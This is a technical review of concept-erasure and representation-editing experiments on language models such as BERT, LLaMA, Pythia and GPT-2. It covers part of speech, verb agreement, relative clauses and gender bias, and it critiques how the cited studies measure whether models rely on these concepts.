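The loss is in bits per byte, the average number of bits needed to encode each byte of text using the model's predictions. An ordinary English letter takes one byte. A lower loss is better, and one extra bit means the model gives the actual text half as much probability per byte. The last column shows the loss of a unigram predictor, which ignores context and gives every token a probability equal to its overall frequency.

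| Model | Unedited | Random control | LEACE | SAL | Unigram predictor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B | 0.69 | 0.69 | 1.73 | 3.24 | 2.90 |
| LLaMA 13B | 0.66 | 0.66 | 1.84 | 3.26 | 2.90 |
| LLaMA 30B | 0.62 | 0.62 | 1.96 | 3.16 | 2.90 |
| Pythia 160M | 0.90 | 0.99 | 2.79 | 3.53 | 2.66 |
| Pythia 1.4B | 0.70 | 0.72 | 2.25 | 3.44 | 2.66 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 0.64 | 0.66 | 3.57 | 4.17 | 2.66 |
| Pythia 12B | 0.62 | 0.63 | 3.20 | 4.69 | 2.66 |

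Scrubbing with LEACE raised the loss of every model by at least 1 bit per byte, while the random control raised it by at most 0.09. Belrose and colleagues call this strong evidence that such models rely heavily on linearly encoded part of speech. The contrast with the control supports some reliance, although random edits change the hidden states less than LEACE does. The other two columns give reasons to doubt that the size of the increase shows heavy reliance.

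### What the cruder eraser adds

SAL, or spectral attribute removal, is an earlier eraser by Shao, Ziser and Cohen. Belrose and colleagues used a full-rank version, which projects out every direction that covaries with the labels. Like LEACE, it makes the concept unreadable to linear probes, but unlike LEACE, it doesn't use whitening or add the average back. They show that it is the same as mean projection for a concept with two values. The two methods should also match for concepts with more values if mean projection removes all the class directions together, because both then project out the same space. The SAL column is therefore a fair guide to what mean projection would do at every layer.

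SAL raised the loss 1.2 to 2.5 times as much as LEACE did. Belrose and colleagues attribute the difference to SAL damaging other useful features, and note that they would have overestimated the effect of part of speech if they had used only SAL. Using LEACE may also lead to an overestimate. It makes the smallest mean squared change at each layer, but this does not guarantee the smallest effect on predictions, and the side effects of one edit can add to those of the next.

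### Comparison with a predictor that ignores context

After scrubbing with LEACE, the three LLaMA models still had losses well below the unigram predictor's 2.90 bits per byte, so they still made good use of context. Context lowers the unedited 7B model's loss by 2.21 bits per byte compared with the unigram predictor, and scrubbing reversed 1.04 bits of that reduction, or 47%. For the 30B model, scrubbing reversed 59%. The larger model may rely more on part of speech, but it also has more layers and so undergoes more edits.

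Only one of the four Pythia models, the 1.4B version, stayed below its unigram loss of 2.66. The 160M model ended 0.13 bits above it, the 12B model 0.54 and the 6.9B model 0.91. Missing information alone cannot explain this. A model that lost everything it knew about the context could still predict tokens by their frequencies, and would then do about as well as the unigram predictor. To do clearly worse, it has to give high probability to the wrong tokens. This suggests that the edited hidden states mislead the later layers as well as depriving them of information. (This is an inference from the table, not a conclusion that Belrose and colleagues draw.)

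The amount by which a model's loss exceeds the unigram loss is only a minimum for this kind of damage. The scrubbed models still had information besides part of speech, such as the topic of the text and much of the identity of the preceding words. If they had used it well, they should have done much better than a predictor with no context. Some of LLaMA's increase may therefore also come from misleading hidden states, although its figures can be explained without them. With SAL, all seven models did worse than the unigram predictor.

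Comparing the model families supports the same conclusion. LLaMA 7B and Pythia 6.9B are about the same size and, before the edit, predict their own kinds of text about equally well. Scrubbing raised LLaMA's loss by 1.04 and Pythia's by 2.93. The edits themselves probably disrupt Pythia more, though the experiment can't show why. Pythia is unlikely to rely on part of speech almost three times as much as LLaMA does.

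### Narrower concepts

Part of speech could help with almost any next-word prediction, so scrubbing it should generally worsen predictions, whether or not the scrubbing is precise. Belrose and colleagues recognised this problem and asked for tests on much narrower concepts, with checks on whether the model's behaviour changes in the expected way.

Kumon and Yanaka (2025) come closest to an answer in *Analyzing the Inner Workings of Transformers in Compositional Generalization*. They trained small models, with three encoder and three decoder layers, to translate artificial English sentences into Japanese or convert them into logical formulas. In the training sentences, phrases such as "on the table" modified only direct objects, as in "The child broke a cup on the table". In the test sentences, such phrases modified indirect objects ("gave the girl in the room a hat") or subjects ("The friend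 in the room broke a cup").

The full translation model got 47% of the indirect-object sentences right and none of the subject sentences. Kumon and Yanaka then searched for subnetworks, parts of the model that do better once the remaining weights are switched off. They found subnetworks that translated 91% of the indirect-object sentences and 57% of the subject sentences correctly, and scrubbed syntactic concepts from those subnetworks.

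Removing all information about phrase boundaries brought accuracy close to zero on both tasks. Removing all grammatical functions did the same for the logical formulas, but not for translation. The narrower edits were more informative because they removed syntactic information only about phrases attached to one kind of noun phrase. When Kumon and Yanaka removed phrase boundaries only for modified indirect objects, accuracy on the indirect-object sentences fell much less than when they removed all boundaries. They conclude that the subnetwork solves many of these sentences without the syntactic information that a fully systematic solution would need.

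For the subject sentences, removing phrase boundaries for modified subjects lowered accuracy almost as much as removing them all, but removing them for modified direct objects improved accuracy considerably, especially on the logical formulas. Kumon and Yanaka attribute the improvement to the subnetwork having adapted too closely to modifiers on direct objects. This is unusually good evidence that scrubbing can be precise, because general damage would be unlikely to make a model more accurate.

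Kumon and Yanaka also tested for side effects by training a probe to translate individual content words from the encoder's last hidden states, a task that shouldn't require syntax. For the full model, accuracy fell from 90.1% to 88.8% after they removed phrase boundaries, and to 90.0% after they removed grammatical functions. The largest drop in any subnetwork was about 7 points. Their test of whether the concepts were gone is less convincing. After most edits, a linear probe labelled every word correctly in 0% of sentences, but one mistake per sentence would produce the same result.

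This partly meets the call for narrower tests. The concepts are narrow and some of the changes in behaviour are specific, but the models learned from artificial sentences with a vocabulary of fewer than 800 names, nouns, verbs and adjectives. Narrower tests still appear to be needed for large pretrained models. The scrubbing figures for LLaMA and Pythia date from 2023.

*Decomposing the Depth Profile of Fine-Tuning* (2026) used LEACE to erase negation, sentiment and entailment in BERT and measured the effect at each layer. It took pairs of sentences that differ in the concept and measured how much closer together erasure brought them. At layer 11, the distance shrank by about 10% for negation, 7% for sentiment and 3% for entailment, while random edits of the same size as the eraser's changed it by about 0.1%. Matching the size of the edit is a better control than matching the number of directions.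 However, the smaller distance mainly shows that the eraser removed part of what separates the sentences, and is much weaker evidence about whether BERT uses what was removed.

### Training with an eraser in place

Belrose and colleagues hoped to build scrubbing into training if narrower tests succeeded, so that a model would learn to work without a given concept. They left open whether the model would instead learn to encode the concept non-linearly, where the erasers would miss it, as happened in the DINOv2 experiment. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* also found that training strengthens the non-linear encoding when experimenters keep refitting a linear eraser.

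Erasing more than the means does not reliably solve this. *Slowing Learning by Erasing Simple Features* (2025) edited the training data of image classifiers. LEACE consistently raised their final loss. A quadratic version, which also targets differences in how coordinates vary together, slowed early learning even more. But after about 16 passes through the data, the loss of some networks fell sharply and ended up lower than that of networks trained on unedited data. The paper suggests that the edit had added more complex information about the classes, which the networks learned to use.

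## Grammatical number and relative clauses in verb agreement

An English verb in the present tense agrees in number with its subject, as in "the boy locks the door" and "the boys lock the door". In "the boy with the keys locks the door", the verb is singular because its subject is "boy", even though the plural "keys" is right before it. Researchers call a noun like "keys" a distractor.

Agreement is a more precise test than part of speech because grammar determines in advance which information should matter. Changing the subject's number in the hidden states should change the verb, while changing the distractor's number should not. The experimenter usually hides the verb, compares the model's probabilities for its two forms, such as "locks" and "lock", and counts the model as right if the correct form gets the higher probability. This measure is also narrow, because an edit that damages the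 model's information about boys and doors should affect both forms about equally.

Lasri, Pimentel and colleagues (2022), in *Probing for the Usage of Grammatical Number*, chose verb agreement because a model can't do it well without information about number. BERT does it well, so it almost certainly uses number somewhere, but where and in what form are open questions. The task also tests the erasure method, since removing number should affect BERT's performance if the method works.

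### Erasing number from the subject and the verb

Lasri and colleagues used the 12-layer BERT and a collection of Wikipedia sentences that Linzen, Dupoux and Goldberg published in 2016. They ran INLP at one layer and one position at a time, either the subject or the blank that replaces the verb. The table shows how many points of accuracy BERT lost. Removing the same number of random directions lowered accuracy by at most 1 point in any of these layers.

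| Layer | Directions removed from the subject | Accuracy lost | Directions removed from the blank | Accuracy lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51 | 32 | 13 | 1 |
| 3 | 70 | 29 | 26 | 1 |
| 5 | 37 | 29 | 17 | 0 |
| 6 | 48 | 22 | 21 | 1 |
| 7 | 52 | 9 | 44 | 0 |
| 8 | 64 | 4 | 24 | 0 |
| 9 | 39 | 0 | 22 | 9 |
| 10 | 22 | 0 | 22 | 29 |
| 11 | 39 | 0 | 26 | 33 |
| 12 | 26 | 0 | 33 | 23 |

Erasing number from the subject hurts performance only up to layer 8, and erasing it from the blank clearly hurts only from layer 9. This is expected if BERT passes number from the subject to the blank in the earlier layers and then reads it from the blank. General damage is a poor explanation, because the eraser removed about as many directions from the subject at layer 5 (37) as at layer 9 (39), but performance fell by 29 points at layer 5 and did not fall at layer 9.

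The zeros in the table also show that a single null result can mislead. Erasure in layers 1 to 8 lowered a probe's accuracy at the blank by 30 to 42 points, so it did remove information there. Agreement hardly changed, presumably because later layers recovered the grammatical number from the rest of the sentence.

The size of the largest drops is a poor measure of how strongly BERT relies on number. *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?* (Canby, Davies and colleagues, 2024) uses a version of these sentences in which 70% of subjects are singular and BERT picks the right verb form 98.6% of the time. A model that always chose the singular would therefore lose about 29 points, close to the 32 and 33 in the table. If the edited states had all led to plural verbs, the loss would have been about 68 points. The drop depends on which verb form the model favors after number is erased, and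 on how often that form is correct in the test sentences.

Lasri and colleagues also found that BERT encodes number differently for nouns and verbs. Applying an eraser fitted on verbs to the subject did not hurt verb agreement, nor did applying one fitted on nouns at the blank. The directions their probes learned for the two classes were roughly opposite in the first six layers and mostly at right angles in later ones. The early opposition may come partly from word forms that belong to both classes, such as "hit", which is a singular noun but a plural verb.

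They take the harmless swaps as a sign that their erasers do little general damage, but the swaps may have been harmless only because nouns hardly vary along the verb directions, so the eraser barely moved them. They also fitted a third eraser on nouns and verbs together. A probe trained on this mixture read number perfectly even at the blank, but removing the mixture's directions from the blank had little effect on agreement. A probe can therefore read a concept from directions that the model doesn't use.

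The last experiment blocked attention, the mechanism by which a layer brings information from other tokens into a token's hidden state. Stopping the blank from attending to the subject lowered performance by only about 10 points, even when done over several layers. Stopping every token from attending to the subject lowered it by up to about 40 points, and the effect was largest when attention was blocked in layers 2 to 8. Much of the number information therefore reaches the verb through other words.

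### Switching the relative-clause value

When experimenters erase a concept, they can predict only that agreement will get worse. In *Counterfactual Interventions Reveal the Causal Effect of Relative Clause Representations*, Ravfogel, Prasad and colleagues (2021) wanted an edit that allowed a more specific prediction, so they could test whether BERT uses a concept the way English grammar requires. Their method, AlterRep, makes a hidden state encode whichever value of the concept the experimenter chooses.

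The concept was whether a word is inside a relative clause, a clause that describes a noun. In "The skater the officers love is happy", the relative clause is "the officers love". The verb "is" falls outside it and agrees with "skater". If BERT treated a blank in place of "is" as inside the clause, it should prefer "are", which agrees with "officers".

AlterRep starts by running INLP, which yields m directions at right angles to one another, w₁ to wₘ. Let h_N be what remains of a hidden state h after projecting all of them out. If each direction has length 1, the two edited states are

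h⁺ = h_N + α Σ |wᵢ·h| wᵢ

h⁻ = h_N − α Σ |wᵢ·h| wᵢ.

In h⁺, every component along these directions points toward "inside a relative clause", and in h⁻ every component points toward "outside". The number α scales the size of these components. At α = 0 both formulas give h_N, INLP's erased state, so AlterRep and INLP can use the same directions and differ only in the values they give the components. Ravfogel and colleagues used eight directions and α = 4, so a component of −0.5 becomes 2 in h⁺ and −2 in h⁻.

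The training sentences were designed to keep other information out of the directions. They came from templates, with 4,800 for each of five types of relative clause and two further sets that used nearly the same words without a relative clause. The word "book" is inside a relative clause in "My cousin that liked the book hated movies" and outside one in "My cousin liked the book and hated movies", so the word alone doesn't show whether it is in a relative clause. All verbs were in the past tense, where most English verbs have the same form for singular and plural. The directions were therefore unlikely to encode the verb's number, which would have changed agreement directly.

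Ravfogel and colleagues edited the representation of the blank, one layer at a time, in six BERT models with 2 to 24 layers. They measured the wrong form's share of the combined probability of "is" and "are", using 1,750 sentences for each construction. For comparison, they tested edits along random directions, and sentences where both nouns had the same number, so it shouldn't matter which one the verb agrees with.

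All layers of the models contained information about relative clauses, but switching this information changed the verb as grammar predicts only in the middle layers. In the 12-layer BERT, directions learned from one type of relative clause also affected sentences with other types. Ravfogel and colleagues conclude that this model has a fairly general category of relative clause.

This design gives stronger evidence of how BERT uses a concept than erasure does, because it tests two opposite predictions. Moving the blank "inside" the clause should produce more errors, and moving it "outside" should produce fewer. An edit that merely damaged the model would be unlikely to improve its grammar. The main remaining doubt is that α = 4 may push hidden states further along these directions than ordinary sentences do.

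### Copies that an edit misses

Agreement can also reveal how a model has grouped the words of an ambiguous sentence. In "The woman saw the boy and the dog ___ falling", "was" starts a new clause about the dog, while "were" makes the boy and the dog fall together. Tucker, Qian and Levy (2021), in *What if This Modified That?*, trained probes to predict such groupings, or parses. They then used gradient descent to change the hidden states so that the probe's output moved closer to one of the two parses. They concluded from the model's choice of word that a large BERT model uses information about the parse, but they found no such effect in a BERT model trained to answer questions.

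The second result was probably a false negative. In *When Does Syntax Mediate Neural Language Model Performance?*, Tucker, Eisape and colleagues (2022) point out that a hidden state may encode the parse twice. If the probe uses one copy and the later layers use the other, an edit based on the probe changes only the probe's copy, and the output stays the same.

To test for such copies, they split layer 4's hidden states into two halves of 384 numbers and estimated how much each half revealed about a word's depth in the parse. In the question-answering model, the first half carried 2.7 nats (a unit of information equal to about 1.44 bits), the second half 2.8, and the whole hidden state also 2.8. Either half was therefore nearly as informative as the whole. The pattern was similar in the original BERT, where the first half carried 2.2 nats, the second 2.6, and the whole 2.7.

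They trained the probes with dropout, which hides a random part of the hidden state from the probe at each training step. The probe then can't depend on one copy and has to spread its weights over all of them. At layer 2 of the question-answering model, edits based on ordinary probes shifted the predictions by at most 2 percentage points between parses. With half of the inputs hidden during training, the shift was roughly 20 points. Although dropout made the edits more effective, it made the probes slightly worse at predicting parses.

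The edits could also improve the model's answers. Tucker and colleagues wrote questions such as "The person saw the keys by the cabinet which was green. What was green?", where only "was" shows that the answer is the cabinet. The question-answering model did better after they edited its fourth layer toward the correct parse. But in two models trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another, no edit shifted the probabilities by more than 1 point. These models gave the same answer for every ambiguous test sentence, so it is hard to tell whether they don't use syntax or assigned that answer too high a probability for an edit to make a difference.

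Multiple copies of grammatical number within one hidden state are a greater problem for value switching than for erasure, because switching the value through one probe or a few directions can leave the other copies with the old value. Neither method changes copies at other positions, which Lasri and colleagues' attention experiment suggests exist.

### Measuring completeness and selectivity

Canby and colleagues proposed a common way to score such edits and applied it to six methods for removing or switching the subject's number in BERT. They trained separate "validation probes" on sentences not used to fit the edits. One probe predicts the number of the subject at the blank, and the other predicts the number of the distractor, a noun just before the verb that isn't its subject. They chose training sentences in which the two numbers were independent, since otherwise a probe for one could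 partly rely on the other. At the last layer, the subject probe was right 99.4% of the time and the distractor probe 88.4%.

Completeness is how fully the edit changes the target concept. Let P be the first probe's probabilities after the edit, and let δ be the total variation distance, half the sum of the absolute differences between two sets of probabilities. For value switching, completeness is

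C = 1 − δ(P, P*),

where P* gives the new value a probability of 1. If the edit should make a subject plural and the probe gives "plural" a probability of 0.9, completeness is 0.9. For erasure, the target is instead the uniform distribution U, which gives all k values the same probability:

C = 1 − (k/(k − 1)) δ(P, U).

With two values, completeness equals 1 − 2|p − 0.5|, where p is the probability the probe assigns to either value. Completeness is 1 if the probe assigns 0.5 to both values, and 0.2 if it assigns 0.9 to one and 0.1 to the other.

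Selectivity is how little the edit changes other concepts. If Q and Q′ are the second probe's probabilities before and after the edit, then

S = 1 − δ(Q′, Q)/m, with m = max(1 − min Q, max Q).

Dividing by m, the largest possible change, keeps the score between 0 and 1. Reliability is the harmonic mean of average completeness C and average selectivity S over the test sentences, R = 2CS/(C + S). It is low if either score is low. An attempted switch that changes nothing has perfect selectivity but a completeness near 0, so its reliability is near 0.

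Two of the six methods, INLP and RLACE, remove grammatical number. RLACE looks for a small set of directions whose removal leaves even the best linear probe as inaccurate as possible. The other four methods switch number between singular and plural. AlterRep uses the same classifiers as INLP, while FGSM, PGD and AutoAttack are gradient methods that change the hidden state until a non-linear probe predicts the other value. Each method's strength is adjustable, and the table shows the last-layer scores at the strength with the highest reliability.

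| Method | Type of edit | Completeness | Selectivity | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlterRep | linear switch | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.83 |
| FGSM | gradient switch | 0.89 | 0.40 | 0.55 |
| AutoAttack | gradient switch | 0.84 | 0.37 | 0.51 |
| PGD | gradient switch | 0.73 | 0.39 | 0.51 |
| INLP | removal | 0.33 | 0.78 | 0.46 |
| RLACE | removal | 0.30 | 0.78 | 0.43 |

The gradient methods were the most reliable in layers 1 to 9, and AlterRep in layers 10 to 12. The removal methods were the least reliable in nearly every layer. Canby and colleagues suggest that BERT may encode number less linearly in its earlier layers, where non-linear edits do better. The scores for earlier layers reflect only what the validation probes detect. Lasri and colleagues found that erasing number at the blank before layer 9 hardly affects the verb, so even a complete edit there could show little about BERT's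 behaviour.

Canby and colleagues measured the effect on agreement only at the last layer. With AlterRep, BERT's accuracy fell from 98.6% to nearly zero at most strengths, so it chose the wrong verb form almost every time. This is good evidence of sufficiency, because supplying the opposite grammatical number was enough to change the verb. The gradient methods could lower accuracy as much, but only at strengths beyond their most reliable setting. With INLP, accuracy fell further at the more reliable settings, while RLACE showed no clear relationship between reliability and accuracy.

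### Whether removal is a poor test

Canby and colleagues conclude from these scores that removing a concept may not be an effective way to test whether a model uses it. The weak point of the argument is the completeness score for removal, which requires the probe to give singular and plural equal probabilities. A probe can fail to do that even if the hidden state contains no information about number.

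Suppose hidden states vary along one line, with singular subjects at 1 and plural ones at −1, and 70% of subjects are singular. A probe gives "singular" a probability of 1/(1 + e^(−10x)) at point x, which classifies every subject correctly. Projecting the line out moves every state to 0, where the probe gives singular and plural a probability of 0.5 each, so completeness is 1. LEACE would move every state to the average, 0.4, where the probe gives "singular" a probability of 0.98, so completeness is 0.04. Neither set of edited states holds any information about number, because all the states within each set are identical. The scores differ only because the two methods move the states to different points.

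INLP's completeness of 0.33 means that, on average, the probe still gave one of the two values a probability of about 0.83. Part of the reason is probably that INLP left non-linear traces of the number, which the non-linear validation probes detected, since INLP's completeness was higher when Canby and colleagues used linear validation probes. But the probe may also have leaned toward one value regardless of the true number. The probe's accuracy after erasure would help separate these cases, because a probe that leans the same way every time does no better than always guessing one value.

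Most erasure studies retrain the probe on erased states, which shows what information remains. Canby and colleagues deliberately don't, arguing that BERT never adapts to erased states, so a probe that stands in for BERT shouldn't either. This is a reasonable argument about behaviour. If a probe that hasn't been retrained confidently predicts "singular" from an erased state, BERT's output layer may do the same, and the experimenter would then be testing a switch to the singular for some sentences and no change for others. But a low score for this reason is not evidence that the number is still there. Canby and colleagues themselves suspect that validation probes transfer badly to erased states, since no English sentence has a subject without number, and they count this against erasure.

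They also observe that the more reliable methods had larger effects on BERT's agreement, and take this as support for the reliability score. But part of the difference between switching and removal would be expected even if both worked perfectly. A perfect switch should make BERT wrong every time, lowering accuracy by almost 99 points. A perfect removal should leave it guessing, lowering accuracy by about 29 points if it always chose the singular and about 49 if it chose at random.

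Lasri and colleagues' results are another reason not to dismiss removal. INLP lowered agreement accuracy by up to 33 points where random edits did almost nothing, and they used it to find the layers between which number moves from the subject to the verb. Canby and colleagues also did not test the gentler erasers, mean projection and LEACE. Their comparison shows that AlterRep is better for finding out what happens to the verb when BERT's last layer encodes the other number, but not how well a good eraser could show that BERT needs the number at all.

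### Switching number in larger models

*Inference Time Causal Probing in LLMs* (Khorasani, Salehkaleybar and colleagues, 2026) introduced a switching method called HDMI and used the same scores to test it on two models. Llama-3-8B-Instruct, with 8 billion parameters, is much larger than BERT, and Pythia-70M is smaller. HDMI changes the hidden state to raise the model's score for one word relative to another, such as "are" relative to "is", and doesn't need a probe to find its direction.

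At the last layer this is simple, because each word's score is a weighted sum of the hidden state's coordinates. If w_are and w_is are the weights for the two words, the gap between their scores grows fastest along w_are − w_is. Khorasani and colleagues took 30 steps of size 1 in this direction, so the edited state is

h′ = h + 30(w_are − w_is).

On the Wikipedia agreement sentences, HDMI had a completeness of 0.94, a selectivity of 0.81 and a reliability of 0.87 in the Llama model. AlterRep's completeness was similar, at 0.95, but its selectivity was 0.65 and its reliability 0.77. FGSM and PGD had reliabilities of only 0.42 and 0.47. In Pythia-70M, HDMI's reliability was 0.89, while AlterRep's was 0.49 because its selectivity was only 0.32. On one of the other grammatical tasks, however, HDMI's reliability in the Llama model was 0.63, while FGSM's was 0.96.

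HDMI can't show that a model uses number to choose its verbs, because the edit is designed to raise the score of the other verb form and would do so even in a model with no concept of number. Khorasani and colleagues therefore judge it by validation probes rather than the model's output. They found that pushing the Llama model's last layer toward the other verb form also makes a separate probe predict the other number, with little change to a second probe's prediction about the distractor. They compared HDMI only with other switching methods, so their results are not evidence for or against removal in larger models.

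## Gender in occupation and sentiment predictions

A model needs information about grammatical number to choose the right verb form, but it could guess a person's profession or mood without information about gender. Whether it uses gender anyway is an open question for each model, and it matters if, for example, a company uses the model to sort job applications.

Experiments on gender often merge two questions. The first is whether an existing model relies on gender, meaning that its output changes when an experimenter erases gender from its hidden states and leaves the rest of the model alone. The second is whether gender remains available after erasure, meaning that a classifier trained on the erased hidden states can still use it. The answers can differ because the existing model may use only one trace of gender, while a new classifier can learn to use others.

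### Professions in short biographies

Belrose and colleagues tested LEACE on short biographies labeled with each person's profession and gender (female or male). They ran each biography through BERT and kept the last-layer hidden state at the marker that BERT places before every text. A linear classifier (logistic regression) then predicted the profession from this hidden state. BERT itself was not trained to name professions, so the experiment tests the classifier's reliance on gender, not BERT's.

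To measure bias, they compared true positive rates. The true positive rate for a profession is the share of its members whom the classifier assigns to it. If the classifier recognises 90% of female nurses and 70% of male nurses, the gap for nurses is 0.2. The overall gap is the root mean square over the set C of professions:

gap = √( (1/|C|) Σ (TPR for women − TPR for men)² ).

Squaring removes the sign, so the overall gap doesn't show which gender the classifier recognises better. To examine this, Belrose and colleagues calculated the correlation across professions between the gap and the percentage of women.

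| Classifier and hidden states | Accuracy | Gap | Correlation with share of women |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original classifier, unedited states | 79.3% | 0.198 | 0.867 |
| Original classifier, erased states | 77.3% | 0.084 | 0.392 |
| Refitted classifier, erased states | 78.1% | 0.158 | – |

(The paper's set-up describes a classifier trained on erased states, but it reports the refitted classifier separately. The middle row therefore almost certainly comes from the original classifier.)

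The 58% fall in the gap, from 0.198 to 0.084, is the best evidence that the original classifier relied on gender or something closely tied to it. Only the hidden states changed, and LEACE removes a single direction from them for a concept with two values, so general damage to the hidden states is unlikely to explain the fall.

The correlation shows that the original classifier tended to recognise women better in professions where most people are women, and men better where most are men. After erasure, this pattern was much weaker. The correlation could stay high even if every gap were tiny, so it is useful mainly alongside the size of the gaps.

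Erasing gender information lowered accuracy by only 2 points, but the classifier may have used gender more than this small drop suggests. If it uses gender to settle doubtful cases, it will classify more female nurses correctly but fewer male ones, and the effects on accuracy will largely cancel out.

### What a new classifier can recover

Refitting the classifier on the erased states undid about two thirds of the reduction in the gap and raised accuracy by 0.8 points. This is consistent with LEACE's guarantee that no linear classifier can predict gender from the erased states. The guarantee implies that the score a linear classifier gives any profession has the same average over all women as over all men. The gap compares women and men within one profession, which the guarantee doesn't cover.

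For example, let the first coordinate of a hidden state be 1 for nurses and 0 for everyone else, and let the second be 1 for women and 0 for men. Suppose there are equally many women and men, and 80% of the women and 20% of the men are nurses. LEACE makes the second coordinate constant. It also has to equalise the averages on the first coordinate, which are 0.8 for women and 0.2 for men, so it lowers every woman's value by 0.3 and raises every man's by 0.3. Female nurses are now at 0.7 and male nurses at 1.3, though both were at 1 before the edit. With some noise in the hidden states, a classifier that predicts "nurse" from high values will miss more female nurses than male ones.

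The biography experiment doesn't show whether this happened, because the overall gap has no sign and the 0.158 could include professions in which the bias has changed direction. The refitted classifier's gap is little evidence of how much the original classifier relied on gender. It does show that LEACE would not be enough to make a newly trained classifier treat women and men alike.

Non-linear classifiers can recover much more. In the example, the four groups end up at 0.7, 1.3, −0.3 and 0.3, so a classifier with several thresholds could identify everyone's gender. *Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (2025) reports that after LEACE, a non-linear classifier could still predict gender from biographies in the same collection with 98.6% accuracy, which no linear classifier could achieve.

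Stronger erasers also damage other information. On word vectors, the same paper found that gender could still be predicted with 96.3% accuracy after LEACE, while the vectors' match with human judgments of word similarity barely changed, from 0.70 to 0.69. An eraser called FaRM reduced gender prediction to 52.7%, close to guessing, but the match with human judgments fell to 0.57. *MUtE* (Saillenfest, 2026) still describes general non-linear erasure as an open problem.

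### Training BERT to forget gender

Feder, Oved and colleagues (2020), in *CausaLM*, removed concepts by training BERT further instead of projecting its hidden states. Their method also protects a second concept that might otherwise disappear along with the first. The training loss is

L = L_words + L_sentences + L_protected − λ L_target.

The first two terms are the losses for BERT's original training tasks, filling in blanks and judging whether one sentence follows another. L_protected is the loss of a classifier that predicts the protected concept, and L_target is the loss of one that predicts the concept to forget. Because L_target is subtracted, training changes BERT's weights to make the target classifier worse, while the classifier itself is trained to improve. λ sets the weight of the subtracted term. When the target was gender, Feder and colleagues protected race, and vice versa.

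They then trained one mood classifier on ordinary BERT and another on the forgetful BERT. For each test sentence, they added up the absolute differences between the two classifiers' probabilities for each mood. They averaged these sums to estimate the concept's effect.

Feder and colleagues could check the estimates by changing the gender or race suggested by a test sentence and directly measuring how the ordinary classifier's output changed. The test data consisted of 33,738 sentences built from 42 templates. For gender, "Sara feels excited as she walks to the gym" became "Dan feels excited as he walks to the gym". For race, they swapped names common among European Americans and names common among African Americans. They built three versions of the data, in which the correlation between the concept and the mood was close to zero, about 0.07, or about 0.24.

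| Concept and correlation with mood | Effect of rewriting | CausaLM | INLP | Simple comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender, none | 0.086 | 0.125 | 0.313 | 0.020 |
| Gender, weak | 0.113 | 0.135 | 0.331 | 0.076 |
| Gender, stronger | 0.210 | 0.241 | 0.437 | 0.057 |
| Race, none | 0.014 | 0.046 | 0.591 | 0.080 |
| Race, weak | 0.027 | 0.040 | 0.621 | 0.044 |
| Race, stronger | 0.345 | 0.332 | 0.650 | 0.190 |

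(The simple comparison is the difference between the average predictions for the two groups of sentences, with no intervention.)

CausaLM's estimates were all within 0.04 of the effect of rewriting, and Feder and colleagues conclude that the method recovers the true effect. It clearly separates large effects from small ones but is less reliable among the small ones. Its estimate for race in the uncorrelated data is more than three times the true effect and exceeds its estimate in the weakly correlated data, although the true effect is smaller in the uncorrelated data.

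The two columns also measure different things, because rewriting switches a person's gender while CausaLM removes it. Suppose there are only two moods, and the ordinary classifier gives "joy" a probability of 0.7 for Sara and 0.5 for Dan. A classifier that can't use gender might give 0.6 to both. Rewriting then changes the probabilities by a total of 0.4, but removing gender changes them by only 0.2. Perfect removal could therefore give an estimate of half the effect of rewriting. The close match in the table may partly come from unrelated differences between the two classifiers, which usually raise the estimate because it adds up absolute differences.

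A separate experiment on adjectives in reviews avoids this mismatch because the rewriting deletes the adjectives instead of switching them. The effects of deletion were 0.397, 0.376 and 0.634 in three versions of the data, and CausaLM's estimates were 0.385, 0.351 and 0.603. These results are better evidence for the method than the gender results.

INLP overestimated every effect. Feder and colleagues suggest that this may be because it doesn't protect other concepts. But for gender, INLP's estimate exceeded the effect of rewriting by almost the same amount in all three versions (0.227, 0.218 and 0.227), which looks more like a fixed error from the procedure. Part of that error may come from the classifier rather than from erasure, because Feder and colleagues used the one that comes with the INLP software for the INLP estimates. A control with random directions and the same classifier would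 have shown how much to subtract.

The study also gives a reason for caution about the biography results. For gender, the differences in true positive rates were 0.003, 0.014 and 0.003 in the three versions, although the effect of rewriting more than doubled from the first version to the last. True positive rates change only when the top-ranked answer changes, so gender can affect most of a classifier's probabilities while the difference in rates stays small.

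### Why retraining changes the question

CausaLM compares two classifiers trained separately on two versions of BERT with different weights. It therefore estimates how a model trained without access to gender would differ from one trained with it. Whether the ordinary classifier relies on gender is a separate question, because the classifier trained without gender can learn substitutes for it.

In the mood data, for instance, Feder and colleagues added neutral sentences that correlate with particular moods. A classifier without gender might learn to use these sentences more. If they substituted perfectly for gender, the two classifiers would give the same probabilities and the estimated effect would be zero, even if the ordinary classifier relied heavily on gender. Otherwise, the estimate would include changes in how the classifier uses the neutral sentences. Feder and colleagues also trained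 another version of BERT on the same text without the forgetting task, which shows how much further training alone changes the predictions. That comparison can't separate the loss of gender from the use of substitutes.

A developer who plans to train a new classifier needs to know the effect of substitutes, but the biography experiment's test with a fixed classifier is more relevant to someone studying an existing model.

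### Supplying gender from another input

In *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*, Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020) changed a word in the input to a fixed model, then transferred parts of the model's internal state between the original and changed inputs. This was an early form of activation patching and involved no erasure. Most of their experiments used GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 family of models that predict the next word.

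Given "The nurse said that", one version of GPT-2 gave "he" a probability of 3.1% and "she" 22.4%, a he-to-she ratio of about 0.14. Replacing "nurse" with "man" raised the ratio to 13.1. Vig and colleagues define the total effect as the new ratio divided by the old one, minus 1, which is about 93 here. The indirect effect of a neuron (one coordinate of a hidden state) is the change in the ratio when the input still contains "nurse" but that neuron is set to its value for "man". The direct effect is the change when the input contains "man" but the neuron is held at its value for "nurse".

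The average total effect over 2,873 prompts, made from 17 templates and 169 professions, was 112 in the small GPT-2 and 0.12 in an untrained copy, so training produced the association. Transferring about 4% of the neurons at the profession word had as much effect as transferring all of them, and more than half of that 4% came from the word vectors and the first layer.

Vig and colleagues also studied attention heads, the separate units that carry out attention within a layer, using sentences such as "The nurse examined the farmer for injuries because she". Transferring 10 of the 144 heads matched the effect of transferring all 144, and the most important heads were in the middle layers. BERT and similar models gave mixed results that depended on how the researchers scored the possible continuations.

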